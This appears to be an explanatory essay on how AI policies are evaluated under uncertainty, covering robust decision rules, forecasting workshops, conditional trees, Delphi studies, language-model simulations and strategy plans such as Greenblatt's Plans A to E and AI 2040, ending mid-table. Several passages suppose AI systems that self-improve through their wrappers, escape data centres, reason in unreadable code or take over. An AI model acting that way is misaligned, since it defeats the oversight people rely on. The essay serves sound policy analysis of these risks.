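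Policymakers can match the timing of each kind of policy to the evidence that matters for it. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern even if nobody outside the company can use it. Governments should support research and train talent continuously, since stopping and restarting is expensive. They can expand help for workers when job losses or falling wages appear in the data, if the programmes already exist.

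Plans of this kind need indicators to watch. RAND's examples include AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume a long timeline.

A government could apply this to the earlier example by starting with Q and switching to R if an indicator signals fast progress. Suppose that, because the switch comes late, the plan scores 7 under fast progress instead of R's 9. That is still 2 points more than Q's 5, and the plan equals Q in the other two futures if there is no false alarm. But if the government switches by mistake when progress is only medium, it gets R's 3 instead of Q's 6, a loss of 3 points. If medium and fast progress are equally likely, and the indicator gives the signal equally often in both, the government would do better to ignore the signal and keep Q.

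The signal must also come early enough:

*time from signal to harm > time to confirm it + time to decide + time to act*

With Kokotajlo's inputs, the AI Futures Model projected 16 months between an Automated Coder and superintelligence. Suppose a government treats the Automated Coder as its signal to act, then needs three months to confirm it, six to agree on a response and twelve to put controls in place. The controls would arrive after 21 months, five months after superintelligence. Waiting for a signal is therefore riskiest when progress is fast, unless the government has passed the laws and trained the inspectors beforehand.

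In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend using these indicators to prompt a reassessment rather than an automatic response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests that their designers expected to last for years, and none of these milestones changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to set in advance, people dispute their significance when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

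This is sensible, but the water plan worked partly because the agency had agreed to act once the gap between supply and demand passed a certain size. A government that has only promised to reassess can keep reassessing without acting. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement over whether AI has crossed a threshold can itself block action. Commitments can also weaken before anyone needs them. Several AI companies have promised specific safety measures if their models reach specific capabilities, but Anthropic's February 2026 policy makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. A government could at least settle in advance who must decide, by what deadline and with what legal powers, even if it leaves the response open.

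### Are robust policies too mild?

A critic could object that these methods favour mild policies, which do little harm in most futures but don't help enough in the worst one. In the example, Q scores 5 if progress is fast. If any score below 8 in that future means that people lose control of AI, choosing Q would lead to that outcome, even though its worst regret is small.

The fault here lies in the scores, not in the regret rule. Q falls 4 points short whether progress is slow or fast, and the rule treats both shortfalls as equally bad. But the shortfall under slow progress might mean a somewhat weaker economy, and the one under fast progress a catastrophe. Suppose each point under fast progress matters three times as much. Q's regret there rises to 12, while R's worst regret is still 10, so the government should choose R. The choice switches from Q to R once those points matter more than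 2.5 times as much.

But planners who correct the scores can easily make the opposite mistake. If human extinction counts as a million points, the regret rule will select whichever policy does most to prevent it, however unlikely extinction is and however badly the policy does in other futures. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about the popular argument that governments should plan for early AGI because preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. Taken to an extreme, that argument can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions. To set a limit, planners have to estimate how likely the catastrophe is and how much the policy would reduce the risk.

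The tests on AI policy partly support the critic. CFG deliberately favoured robust and politically feasible options over those that suit one scenario or face strong opposition. None of its twenty options would cap or pause AI development, although one would help other countries verify an agreement to do so. But several options are ambitious. Unifying Europe's capital markets, for example, means harmonising the insolvency laws of 27 countries. CFG's method mainly excludes policies that would be a mistake in some scenarios, such as an emergency brake on AI, rather than ambitious policies in general.

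The capability study compared the capabilities needed in existential scenarios with those needed in less extreme global catastrophes. The existential scenarios required only four additional capabilities, all forms of containment, aimed at computing power, AI models, systems in use and the infrastructure they run on. (The team had not yet rated the severity of its cyberattack scenarios.) This suggests that a government could spend most of its budget on capabilities that are useful in many crises and fund these four separately, as insurance against the worst ones. That can be reasonable even if the government doesn't expect the worst case, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

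I find the dependence on the choice of scenarios harder to answer. If the government in the example removes slow progress from its table, the worst regrets become 9 for P, 4 for Q and 3 for R. R now ranks first, although none of the remaining scores has changed. Adding a policy can also change the ranking. If somebody proposes a Policy S that scores 16 if progress is slow and 0 otherwise, Q's worst regret rises to 10 and P's stays at 9. Q then falls behind P because of a policy the government may never adopt.

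Including every possible future isn't practical. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues that lists 14 uncertain features of AI's development, with 15,116,544 possible combinations. The researchers used expert forecasts to reduce these to four scenarios, so they relied on the kind of prediction that scenario planning was meant to avoid. In a study of EU competition law, Hua and Belfield had 486 combinations and mostly considered each factor separately. This approach is manageable, but an analyst using it would have missed the weakness in the California water plan.

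Mengesha and colleagues admit that giving every scenario equal weight gives more influence to the kinds of crisis with more scenarios. They checked their scenarios against the British government's five pictures of 2030 and found that each scenario could happen in at least two. They conclude that a government can't dismiss these crises as outside its own range of expectations. But few of the scenarios fit Slow Burn, one of the five pictures, so an official who thinks that future likely has much less reason to prepare for these crises.

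Planners can at least test how fragile their choice is by adding awkward futures and removing familiar ones. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* describes this for flood protection, where planners use the first round of results to revise both their list of futures and their wall designs. When removing a future changes the answer, they have to ask how likely that future is. A government that leaves slow progress out of the table is in effect giving it a probability of zero, which is a forecast even if unintended. The omission favors R, which has the highest expected score whenever the probability of slow progress is below about 8 percent.

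## How do forecasters estimate what a single policy would change?

Forecasters ask people how likely an outcome is with a policy in force and how likely it is without it, then take the difference as the policy's effect. They are trying to be more exact than the Centre for Future Generations was when it compared European policies by having seven staff members score each one from 1 to 3.

### The AI Pathways workshop

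In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop to find the American policies that would do most to reduce the risk from misaligned AI. The institute is a non-profit that had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most advanced AI. The workshop's participants were about 20 experts on AI or AI policy and experienced Metaculus forecasters. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the results.

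The organisers first wrote four scenarios for 2030. They varied the speed of takeoff, along with the number of leading developers, and whether companies and countries cooperate or compete.

| World | What has happened by 2030 |
|---|---|
| The Pause Perdures | After some minor disasters, society has chosen to stop AI at a level not far above GPT-4, and uses it widely |
| Gatekeeper | An international non-governmental organisation controls the only superintelligent system, and a global agreement prevents rivals |
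| Accelerando, Diminuendo | Competing companies build many powerful systems, and people hand them more and more decisions. Life improves until about 2028, then worsens for reasons few people understand, and the population is falling sharply |
| Crash on Takeoff | Cautious developers build AGI in 2026 and control it. In 2028 a company secretly uses a less restricted system to improve itself, and humanity is extinct by 2030 |

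The experts listed and ranked developments that would push the world towards each of these futures. The organisers took the top twenty or so, matched them with government policies and agreements between AI companies, and wrote forecasting questions. Mixed teams of experts and forecasters then answered the questions, with five or six people answering each one on average. The published figures are medians.

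Most of the questions took one of two forms. Some asked how likely a policy was if an event such as an AI accident did or didn't happen first. Others asked how likely a dangerous development was with and without a policy.

The release of Auto-GPT and BabyAGI a few weeks earlier had made one danger topical. These programs surround a language model with code, called a wrapper, that lets the model work through a task by itself. The participants considered whether such a system might repeatedly rewrite its own wrapper, becoming more capable each time. The wrapper sends requests to the model through an API (application programming interface), and one proposed policy would stop models from calling their own APIs. Another, an export control, would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to release a language model above a set level for others to download.

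| Policy | Chance of adoption by 2027 | Outcome | Without the policy | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API restrictions | 7% | AI improves itself through its wrapper | 90% | 67% |
| API restrictions and export controls together | 5% | AI improves itself through its wrapper | 90% | 60% |
| Limits on compute | 15% | More than ten developers at the frontier in 2030 | 51% | 68% |

Metaculus reports that participants were most optimistic about API restrictions and export controls. Based on their forecasts, a campaign that raised the chance of API restrictions by one percentage point would lower the chance of self-improvement by 0.23 points.

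But the winners lead partly because of which outcomes were chosen. The workshop judged compute limits and other hardware policies by how many developers would reach the frontier. Participants expected the limits to help slower companies keep up with the leaders, which could intensify the race. The group that studied the question still thought the limits would do more good than harm, because AI would advance more slowly, but the published results don't give a probability for this benefit. A 23-point fall in self-improvement and a 17-point rise in the chance of a crowded frontier are not on the same scale, so comparing them doesn't show which policy is better.

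The participants thought self-improvement through a wrapper was very likely without a policy, but they gave only a 2 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. Even a policy that made such self-improvement impossible could therefore lower that risk by at most two percentage points.

The participants were more pessimistic about whether policies would be adopted than about whether they would work. They gave a 15 percent chance to mandatory reporting of large training runs by 2026, 7 percent to chip firmware that tracks use by 2028, and 16 percent to a treaty by 2030 that lets the United States and China see each other's large training runs. They gave even odds that three of the largest AI companies would jointly promise before 2027 to hold back development or deployment.

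Some of the forecasts are hard to reconcile. The median estimate for the number of developers at the forefront of transformative AI was four, with an upper quartile of seven. Yet the forecasts in the table give at least a 51 percent chance of more than ten developers at the frontier in 2030. The two questions may refer to different dates, or different small groups may have answered them. Aldred advises treating the forecasts as having low to moderate resilience.

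### Choosing questions by how much the answer would matter

AI Pathways relied on experts' rankings to decide what to ask, while the Forecasting Research Institute tested a method that scores the questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually good forecasting records, for *Conditional Trees* (2024). Each interview began with the possibility that AI would cause human extinction before 2100. The interviewers then asked for earlier events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening and would greatly change the person's estimate of the extinction risk.

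The team wrote 75 questions about possible events, with precise rules for answering each one. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or didn't happen. A *conditional tree* is a diagram of these answers that links each event to the next and shows how much more or less likely the first makes the second.

From these estimates the team calculated each question's *value of information*, meaning how far the answer should be expected to move a forecast. A simple version of the calculation is:

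*value of a question = p × |R₁ − R| + (1 − p) × |R₀ − R|*

*R* is the forecaster's current estimate of the risk, *p* is the chance that the event happens, and *R₁* and *R₀* are what her estimate would be if the event did happen and if it didn't. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the change counts.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 2 percent. One event has a 1 percent chance of happening. It would raise her estimate to 20 percent, and its absence would lower her estimate to about 1.8 percent, so learning whether it happens would change her estimate by an average of 0.36 percentage points. Another event has a 40 percent chance of happening. It would raise her estimate only to 3.5 percent, and its absence would lower her estimate to 1 percent, but learning whether it happens would change her estimate by an average of 1.2 points, more than three times as much.

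McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. The best one asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, and its answer would remove about 6 percent of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. The answer to a platform question about restrictions on compute would remove 0.13 percent.

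That low score doesn't mean that restricting compute would fail, because even an effective policy scores badly if it is unlikely to be adopted. If a policy would halve a 2 percent risk but has only a 1 percent chance of adoption, the question of whether it will be adopted is worth just 0.02 points, because the answer is almost certainly no. Value of information helps a government choose which events to watch. McCaslin and colleagues leave comparing policies to a later stage, in which experts and forecasters would say which ones reduce the risk most and what they would cost.

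The study is also small. Only eight people scored most of the questions, and they made some estimates in under a minute. In August 2024, Metaculus opened ten of the questions to a larger crowd as *Conditional Trees* (2024).

### Asking larger panels

The Forecasting Research Institute has since put policy questions to bigger groups. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The economists expected that, if AI progresses rapidly, job retraining would raise American labour force participation by one percentage point, or about 2.76 million people, and economic growth by 0.2 points. The experts also predicted that rapid progress would lower participation from 62 to 55 percent by 2050. Retraining would therefore offset only a small part of the fall, though the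 economists still supported it.

In 2025 the institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about epidemics that people cause, by accident or on purpose. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median specialist put the yearly risk of one that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. The median rose to 1.5 percent when the specialists assumed that language models would reach several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The same participants also forecast the risk under different safeguards.

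Some policy forecasts estimate only whether a policy will be adopted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of a survey that ended in June 2026. The institute's standing panel of experts gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A lobbyist can use that figure to judge how winnable the issue is, but it doesn't measure how much the restriction would improve safety.

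### What experts want and what they expect

In a *Delphi* study, experts answer anonymous questionnaires over several rounds, usually seeing a summary of one another's answers in between. These studies traditionally aim for agreement, but a *Policy Delphi* is meant to find out where experts disagree about policy and why.

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-round study on European AI policy, run in mid-2024. Of the 203 people invited, 29 took part in at least one round, mostly academics, officials, and staff of think tanks and campaign groups. In the first round, participants rated the probability and desirability of various developments, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

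Participants often rated an outcome's desirability and likelihood very differently. For example, 86 percent considered strong global institutions for governing AI by the end of the decade desirable, but only 28 percent considered them likely. Nearly half wanted severe restrictions on larger and more capable models in the next few years, but few expected them. 81 percent thought AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up, though none of them considered this desirable.

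In the second round, respondents rated six options for keeping the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, from becoming outdated. Two thirds rated money and staff for enforcement as very important. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision before they must fully comply, came last even though the EU has promoted them.

None of this measures a policy's effect, since a participant could rate enforcement 5 out of 5 without saying how much harm the extra inspectors would prevent. The written comments are more useful for estimating effects because they give reasons. For instance, one participant rejected industry self-regulation because it had failed in the UK, where AI developers had promised early access to their models for testing but hadn't provided it.

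The panel was also so small that one answer could change the reported level of agreement. Ojanen and colleagues call a consensus high if more than 80 percent of answers fall in a combined category such as "likely or very likely". The 81 percent who thought governments would fall behind were 18 of 22 people. If one of them had chosen the neutral answer, the share would have dropped to 77 percent and the consensus to medium. Only three responses across both rounds came from industry, which may help explain the panel's low opinion of self-regulation.

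### Having a language model rewrite the future

Experts can't answer separate questions about billions of policy combinations, but a language model can at least assess thousands of them. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* for three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism.

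The researchers started with three short stories about each harm, set in the United States about five years ahead. Members of the public had read the stories and suggested remedies, such as having news publishers disclose their use of AI. The 31 remedies for political manipulation can be combined in just over two billion (2³¹) ways. A program tries some of these combinations, and for each one a language model rewrites the stories as if those remedies were in force. A model then rates the old and new versions from 1 to 5 for how severe the harm is and how many people it affects. The estimated benefit is the drop in the ratings.

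The full score also includes cost, which the four authors judged themselves, and public support:

*score = α × reduction in harm − β × cost + γ × public support*

The user chooses the weights *α*, *β* and *γ*. A *genetic algorithm* then searches for sets of remedies with high scores. It starts with random sets, combines the better ones into new sets, occasionally adds or drops a remedy at random, and repeats until it stops finding improvements.

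| What the weights favour | Average number of remedies chosen | Average fall in severity |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing harm only | 11 | 1.76 |
| Mostly reducing harm | 5 | 1.58 |
| All three equally | 1 | 1.28 |
| Mostly public support | 2 | 1.19 |

Some remedies appeared often regardless of the weights. For political manipulation, 69 percent of the final sets included transparency from technology companies about the data they collect and use. When cost had no weight, two thirds of the runs included at least one remedy that had been ruled out as illegal or technically impossible.

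One remedy achieved nearly three quarters as much as eleven remedies together. That remedy may account for most of the effect, or a language model may write a story with a better outcome whenever it is told that a policy is in force. One way to tell which explanation is right would be to give the model a policy that couldn't possibly help.

Barnett and colleagues checked the model's ratings against people's. They first had six or seven people rate each of 234 stories, but agreement among these raters was only 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The team therefore recruited 109 Americans to rate 18 stories, which gave about 36 ratings for each. The model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility. With only 18 stories, the plausibility figure is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.2 to 0.8.

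The check shows that the model can predict roughly how bad an average reader will find a story. It doesn't test whether the policy would have the effect the story describes. Barnett and colleagues say that they measure perceived harm, and they recommend using the method to decide which policies deserve a proper evaluation.

### Why a helpful treaty can look harmful

Even perfect forecasters could mislead a government that asked them how likely disaster would be with a treaty and without one. Suppose a treaty would reduce the risk of disaster whether the world becomes alarmed about AI or stays calm.

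| | Risk without a treaty | Risk with a treaty | Share of futures with a treaty | Share of futures without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed world | 30% | 20% | 90% | 10% |
| Calm world | 5% | 3% | 10% | 90% |

The forecasters' correct answers would be:

*risk with a treaty = 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 3 = 18.3 percent*

*risk without a treaty = 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5 percent*

The treaty lowers the risk in every world, but it appears to raise it by 10.8 points because governments sign it mostly when things are already dangerous. Without the treaty, the futures in which governments sign it would have had a risk of 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 5 = 27.5 percent, which is 20 points higher than the risk in the other futures. The treaty removes 9.2 of those points, leaving a gap of 10.8.

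A conditional forecast describes the futures in which a policy exists, while a causal estimate compares the same future with and without the policy. The two agree only if the policy is equally likely to be adopted in dangerous and safe futures, or if the forecaster has corrected for the difference in likelihood.

The difference seems to matter in the workshop's forecasts. Participants put the chance of American limits on compute by 2025 at 30 percent if a "moderate catastrophe" happened first and 10 percent if it didn't. A public statement of concern by one senior minister of a major power was enough to count as a moderate catastrophe. If the chance of such a catastrophe by 2025 had been 25 percent, half of the futures with limits would have included one, compared with about a fifth of the futures without limits.

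The error can also flatter a policy. The workshop gave API restrictions a 7 percent chance, and gave a 5 percent chance to API restrictions and export controls together. Five sevenths of the futures with API restrictions therefore have export controls as well. The chance of self-improvement is 60 percent in those futures and 67 percent across all futures with API restrictions, so in the rest it must be:

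*(0.07 × 67 − 0.05 × 60) / 0.02 ≈ 85 percent*

By this calculation, API restrictions alone lower the chance of self-improvement from 90 percent to about 85, not to 67. The 85 is very rough, because medians from small groups may not be consistent with each other and the result changes a lot if the 5 percent is really 4. But the full 23-point drop probably includes the effect of the companion policy.

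In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. It would be easy to make the same mistake here and conclude that a law to slow AI down would cut the risk by eight points. Progress could be slow because AI is harder to build than people thought. If a law slowed it instead, developers might still know how to go faster, and might do so once the law lapsed.

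### Better wordings

The simplest improvement is to ask about each kind of world separately. Forecasters would estimate the treaty's effect in an alarmed world (a reduction of 10 points) and in a calm one (2 points). The organisers would then average the two estimates, using the same mix of worlds with and without the treaty. If half of all futures are alarmed, the average effect is a reduction of 6 points. This works only if the organisers know what makes adoption more likely. McCaslin and colleagues, for example, didn't require the links in their trees to be causal.

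Organisers can also ask about a vote decided by a narrow margin, with questions such as "What is the risk if the Senate approves the treaty by one vote?" and "What is the risk if the treaty falls one vote short?" Both questions concern nearly the same world, so the forecaster learns little about the danger from the result itself. The estimate applies to worlds in which the vote is close, where people may already be fairly alarmed.

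A third wording is "Suppose the treaty comes into force on 1 January 2028 for reasons unrelated to the level of risk, and everything before that date happens as it would have anyway." Forecasters should hold fixed what happened before that date, but not what the treaty is supposed to change. If they also assume that companies then build as many data centres as they would have without the treaty, they rule out the main way a limit on compute could help.

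These questions are harder to score than ordinary conditional questions. With an ordinary one, the organisers can wait to see whether the treaty passes, then check the forecasts for the case that happened, but nobody can observe a treaty that passed for no reason. A government could solve this for some smaller policies, though probably not for a treaty, by using a lottery. For instance, it could draw lots to decide which AI companies get extra inspections. Adoption would then have nothing to do with danger, so the conditional forecast would also be a causal one.

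### Small differences between small probabilities

Suppose a policy would cut a 2 percent risk by a tenth, to 1.8 percent. Many forecasters would write 2 percent both with and without the policy. Forecasters may also disagree about the risk itself by a factor of a hundred, so it matters a great deal whether the same people give both estimates.

| Forecaster | Risk without the policy | Risk with it | Reduction |
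|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.08% | 20% |
| B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 20% |
| C | 2% | 1.5% | 25% |
| D | 5% | 4% | 20% |
| E | 20% | 17% | 15% |

All five think the policy removes between 15 and 25 percent of the risk, even though E's estimate of the risk is 200 times A's. Suppose a second group, with two people like D and nobody like A, had answered the question about the world with the policy. Its median would be 4 percent, compared with the first group's 2 percent without the policy, so the policy would appear to double the risk.

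Statisticians can calculate how much it helps to use the same people:

*spread of the differences = σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))*

Here *σ* is the spread of the forecasts, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two sets of answers. If unrelated groups answer the two questions, *ρ* is zero and the differences vary about 1.4 times as much as the forecasts. If the same people answer both and *ρ* is 0.98, the differences vary only a fifth as much as the forecasts. Organisers should therefore calculate each person's difference or percentage reduction first and then take the median, instead of subtracting one median from the other.

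Close agreement on the size of the reduction can still be misleading. Forecasters who have no idea what a policy would do may all lower their first estimate by a fifth because that seems modest. When forecasters disagree on whether the policy helps or harms, and nobody's reasons are clearly better, the group has not found an effect in either direction.

Some small differences are large enough to act on. The epidemic forecasts rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, which is only 1.2 percentage points. But each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, so the rise means at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year.

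Evidence can also narrow disagreement among forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of the risk of an outbreak moved noticeably closer together after they saw one another's forecasts and the results of a laboratory trial, which tested how much language models help people with biology experiments. Some of that may have been deference to the group. It also helps to know what forecasters disagree about. Karger and colleagues found that experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about when it would arrive. Evidence on the pace of progress would therefore settle little of that dispute.

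Forecasters who can't agree on the size of a risk may still agree on which of two policies reduces it more. If five people each chose a policy at random, the chance that they would all choose the same one is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6 percent. For six people, it is about 3 percent. Even groups as small as those at AI Pathways could therefore have produced useful rankings if everyone had compared the policies by the same outcome.

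Choosing between two policies at a time is easier than ranking a long list. Participants in the Policy Delphi found it hard to rank about seven issues, and several said many options deserved the same rank, so Ojanen and colleagues dropped ranking questions from the second round. Both methods leave out the size of each policy's effect. If all six forecasters prefer inspections to warning labels, a government that can afford only one should choose inspections, but it still wouldn't know whether inspections prevent enough harm to justify their cost.

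## How are whole strategies compared with one another?

The forecasters at AI Pathways judged one or two rules at a time, but the effect of one rule often depends on others. A limit on compute provides less time if only one country obeys it, and the extra time does little good if nobody has decided how to use it. Some researchers therefore compare whole strategies, which are sets of measures meant to get humanity safely through the arrival of superintelligence or to stop anyone from building it.

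### Sorting plans by political will

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts from how much governments and companies are willing to do about misaligned AI. His Plan A needs the most political will and his Plan E almost none.

| Plan | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, under a strong international agreement | Spend about 10 years on safety research and a slow, controlled takeoff |
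| B | The US government | Secures a lead of 1 to 3 years for safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | Spends its lead of 2 to 9 months on safety, then quickly hands the work over to AI |
| D | A small team inside the company | Uses a limited share of the compute to reduce the risk and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost nobody | Makes almost no dedicated effort |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. He also considers how likely each situation is, and concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most, rather than into Plan A.

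As with campaigning for a policy, the value of preparing for a situation is a probability multiplied by a reduction in risk. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the world has a 4 percent chance of ending up in Plan A and a 40 percent chance of Plan D. Research that lowers the risk under Plan D by 3 percentage points lowers the overall risk by 0.40 × 3 = 1.2 points. Only 7 points of risk remain under Plan A, so even research that removed all of it would lower the overall risk by just 0.04 × 7 = 0.28 points.

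Preparing for Plan D can also take few resources. According to *Ten people on the inside*, ten thoughtful employees at a careless company could substantially reduce the risk it poses, and people outside the company could help by doing research that such a small team could use.

The calculation changes for someone who can influence which situation the world ends up in. The gap between Plans E and A is 68 points, so a campaign that moved two percentage points of probability from E to A would, by this calculation, be worth 0.02 × 68 = 1.36 points, slightly more than the research on Plan D. The choice between campaigning and research therefore depends on how much a campaign can achieve. The 68-point gap probably overstates the effect of the agreement itself, since governments that would sign one are likely to be more careful anyway.

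### Writing a plan out as a story

Greenblatt's categories don't show whether a plan would work in practice. In October 2025 the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposed a test for this called *scenario scrutiny*, which means writing a detailed, plausible story in which the plan is carried out and works. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether anyone in the story is ignoring an option that would serve them better.

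One of the project's examples is a law that makes AI developers pay for any harm their systems cause, even if they weren't careless. Suppose Congress passes it in 2026 and events then follow *AI 2027*. The leading American company is using an AI that speeds up its research fifty-fold and may be misaligned, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company may lose control of the AI if it keeps it running, but shutting it down would let the competitor take the lead. The law may have prevented some risky products earlier, but the threat of a lawsuit barely affects this decision, because lawsuits might no longer be possible after an AI takeover.

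A supporter could reply that liability is meant for smaller harms, such as misuse by criminals. The AI Futures Project accepts this. It suggests that the supporter write a story in which the law matters, then ask how likely that story is and how much they had to change their own expectations to write it.

The method also changed the project's plan. Its writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI could replace human coders, then noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and made verification a higher priority in the real world. Someone arguing for a treaty in the abstract could easily have missed the problem, because they wouldn't have to say what inspectors would be using in a particular year.

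Passing the test is weaker evidence for a proposal than failing it is against one, since a good writer can write a story that makes almost any proposal look good. The project compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client would be foolish to hire a builder who had no blueprint, but a blueprint alone isn't enough reason to hire a builder.

### The plan in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project applied the test to a full strategy in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Greenblatt co-wrote with five others. He could do so and still recommend working on Plans C and D without contradicting himself, because the best plan for governments to adopt may be a poor use of one researcher's year. One co-author says that part of the scenario's supplement on alignment research takes what the AI Futures Project calls "a Plan C perspective", with much less time available.

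In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. They resume training larger models in January 2030, once they are confident that nobody can steal the models.

From then on, a ceiling limits how capable AI may become. Both countries raise it at the same rate, while companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek keep training and selling models below it. In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising at about the level of the best human experts, and AI systems at that level work on alignment. Some of them may still be misaligned, so according to Astral Codex Ten, safety at this stage depends mainly on keeping them in data centres they can't escape, with AI from other companies and countries monitoring them. Superintelligence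 arrives in 2040.

The plan also makes all AI research public. Companies publish their training code and algorithms, and keep only the trained models and some of the data secret. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, gives several reasons. Outside experts can test the systems and advise regulators. New companies can catch up, so power is less likely to end up with a single company. Governments can see each other's rules and negotiate until the rules match. And a company has less reason to rush towards a breakthrough that its competitors can copy immediately.

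The drawback is that secret projects can copy it too. The co-author estimated how much would leak under three policies.

| Policy | Share of AI progress that secret projects could use | Share of safety-relevant information that outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| Publish all research | 38% | 90% |
| Let selected auditors see the research and publish filtered reports | 24% | 40% |
| Isolate the auditors and let almost nothing out | 7% | 0% |

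The first column assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. With full publication, 67 percent of the first half leaks and 10 percent of the second, which gives 0.5 × 67 + 0.5 × 10, or about 38 percent. (The original table labels the 67 percent as the share *defended*, but the total works only if it is the share that leaks.)

These leaks help explain why the plan lets compute keep growing. A government can guard a data centre but can't take back a published algorithm, so the plan is designed for most progress to come from larger training runs. Extra compute also lets developers accept a "safety tax", the loss of efficiency from using a safer method. For example, governments could ban models that reason in an internal code people can't read, and developers could use more compute to get the same results from models that reason in words.

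### What is recommended and what is predicted

Plan A is a recommendation, but the AI Futures Project presents the effects of adopting it as predictions. Astral Codex Ten adds that the American government makes only good choices in the story, while everyone else follows their own interests, even when that means trying to thwart America.

| Part of the story | Status |
|---|---|
| The American president offers China a deal | Recommended, and assumed to happen |
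| China accepts | Predicted, if it receives the offer |
| AI research becomes public and a ceiling limits capabilities | Recommended |
| The world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s | Predicted, if the plan is in force |
| Without the deal, superintelligence arrives in 2030 | One possible date, chosen for the story |

The predictions are conditional, so nobody can check most of them unless governments adopt something close to the plan. Growth of 200-fold in ten years means about 70 percent a year, which is far outside historical experience. But the case for the deal doesn't depend on such fast growth, because a race to superintelligence could be just as dangerous if the economy grew by only 5 percent a year.

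The two dates are also less firm than they look. The authors think AI companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years, and they chose a definite date because a story needs one. 2040 is not a recommended deadline either. In the story, people hand some powers to aligned AI that year and superintelligence follows soon after, but Astral Codex Ten says it follows so soon only "for narrative flow". If the AI advised waiting until 2100, people should wait.

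Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who criticised the plan and helped improve it during drafting, calls its approach selective optimism. He objects that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. He would have removed the dates, and would prefer people to hand over power more slowly. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, pointed to a supplement that separates the plan's aspirational parts from its realistic ones. He and his co-authors also say they would prefer a slower handover.

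The supplement should help a careful reader, but the optimism can still do harm. Any recommendation to a president has to assume that the president follows it, so it is fair to assume a wise president in 2029. But the president who signs the deal doesn't choose the ones who take office in 2033 and 2037. If each of them had an 80 percent chance of keeping to the plan, the chance that both would keep to it would be only 64 percent. A plan for one government should allow for the possibility that later governments, like China, will have other priorities.

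### How the authors rank the alternatives

The AI Futures Project contrasts Plan A with four other American responses, called B, C, D and S. The labels B, C and D seem to follow Greenblatt's scheme. In Plan B the US government secures extra time for safety work, in Plan C the leading company uses its own lead for that work, and in Plan D the race continues without a slowdown. Plan S is an indefinite halt to frontier AI development.

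Plan A ranks above Plan D because of what a race is expected to lead to. The expectation is that the winner won't have much of a lead, won't slow down alone and will lose control of its AI. If a company did align its AI, a handful of people would control the world's only superintelligent systems for some months and could use them to take over. Someone who expects AI to remain far below superintelligence until 2050 has little reason to accept the drawbacks of Plan A.

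*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives one co-author's probabilities of a "great future" under three strategies. The crude slowdown in the table below uses strict caps on compute, with no exemption for safety research. The post also cites another co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. The last column combines this estimate with the probabilities, assuming that a failed deal leaves the world with the same chance of a great future as Plan D.

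| Strategy | Chance of a great future if the strategy lasts ten years | With a 50 percent chance that the deal fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A, carried out well | 95% | 57.5% |
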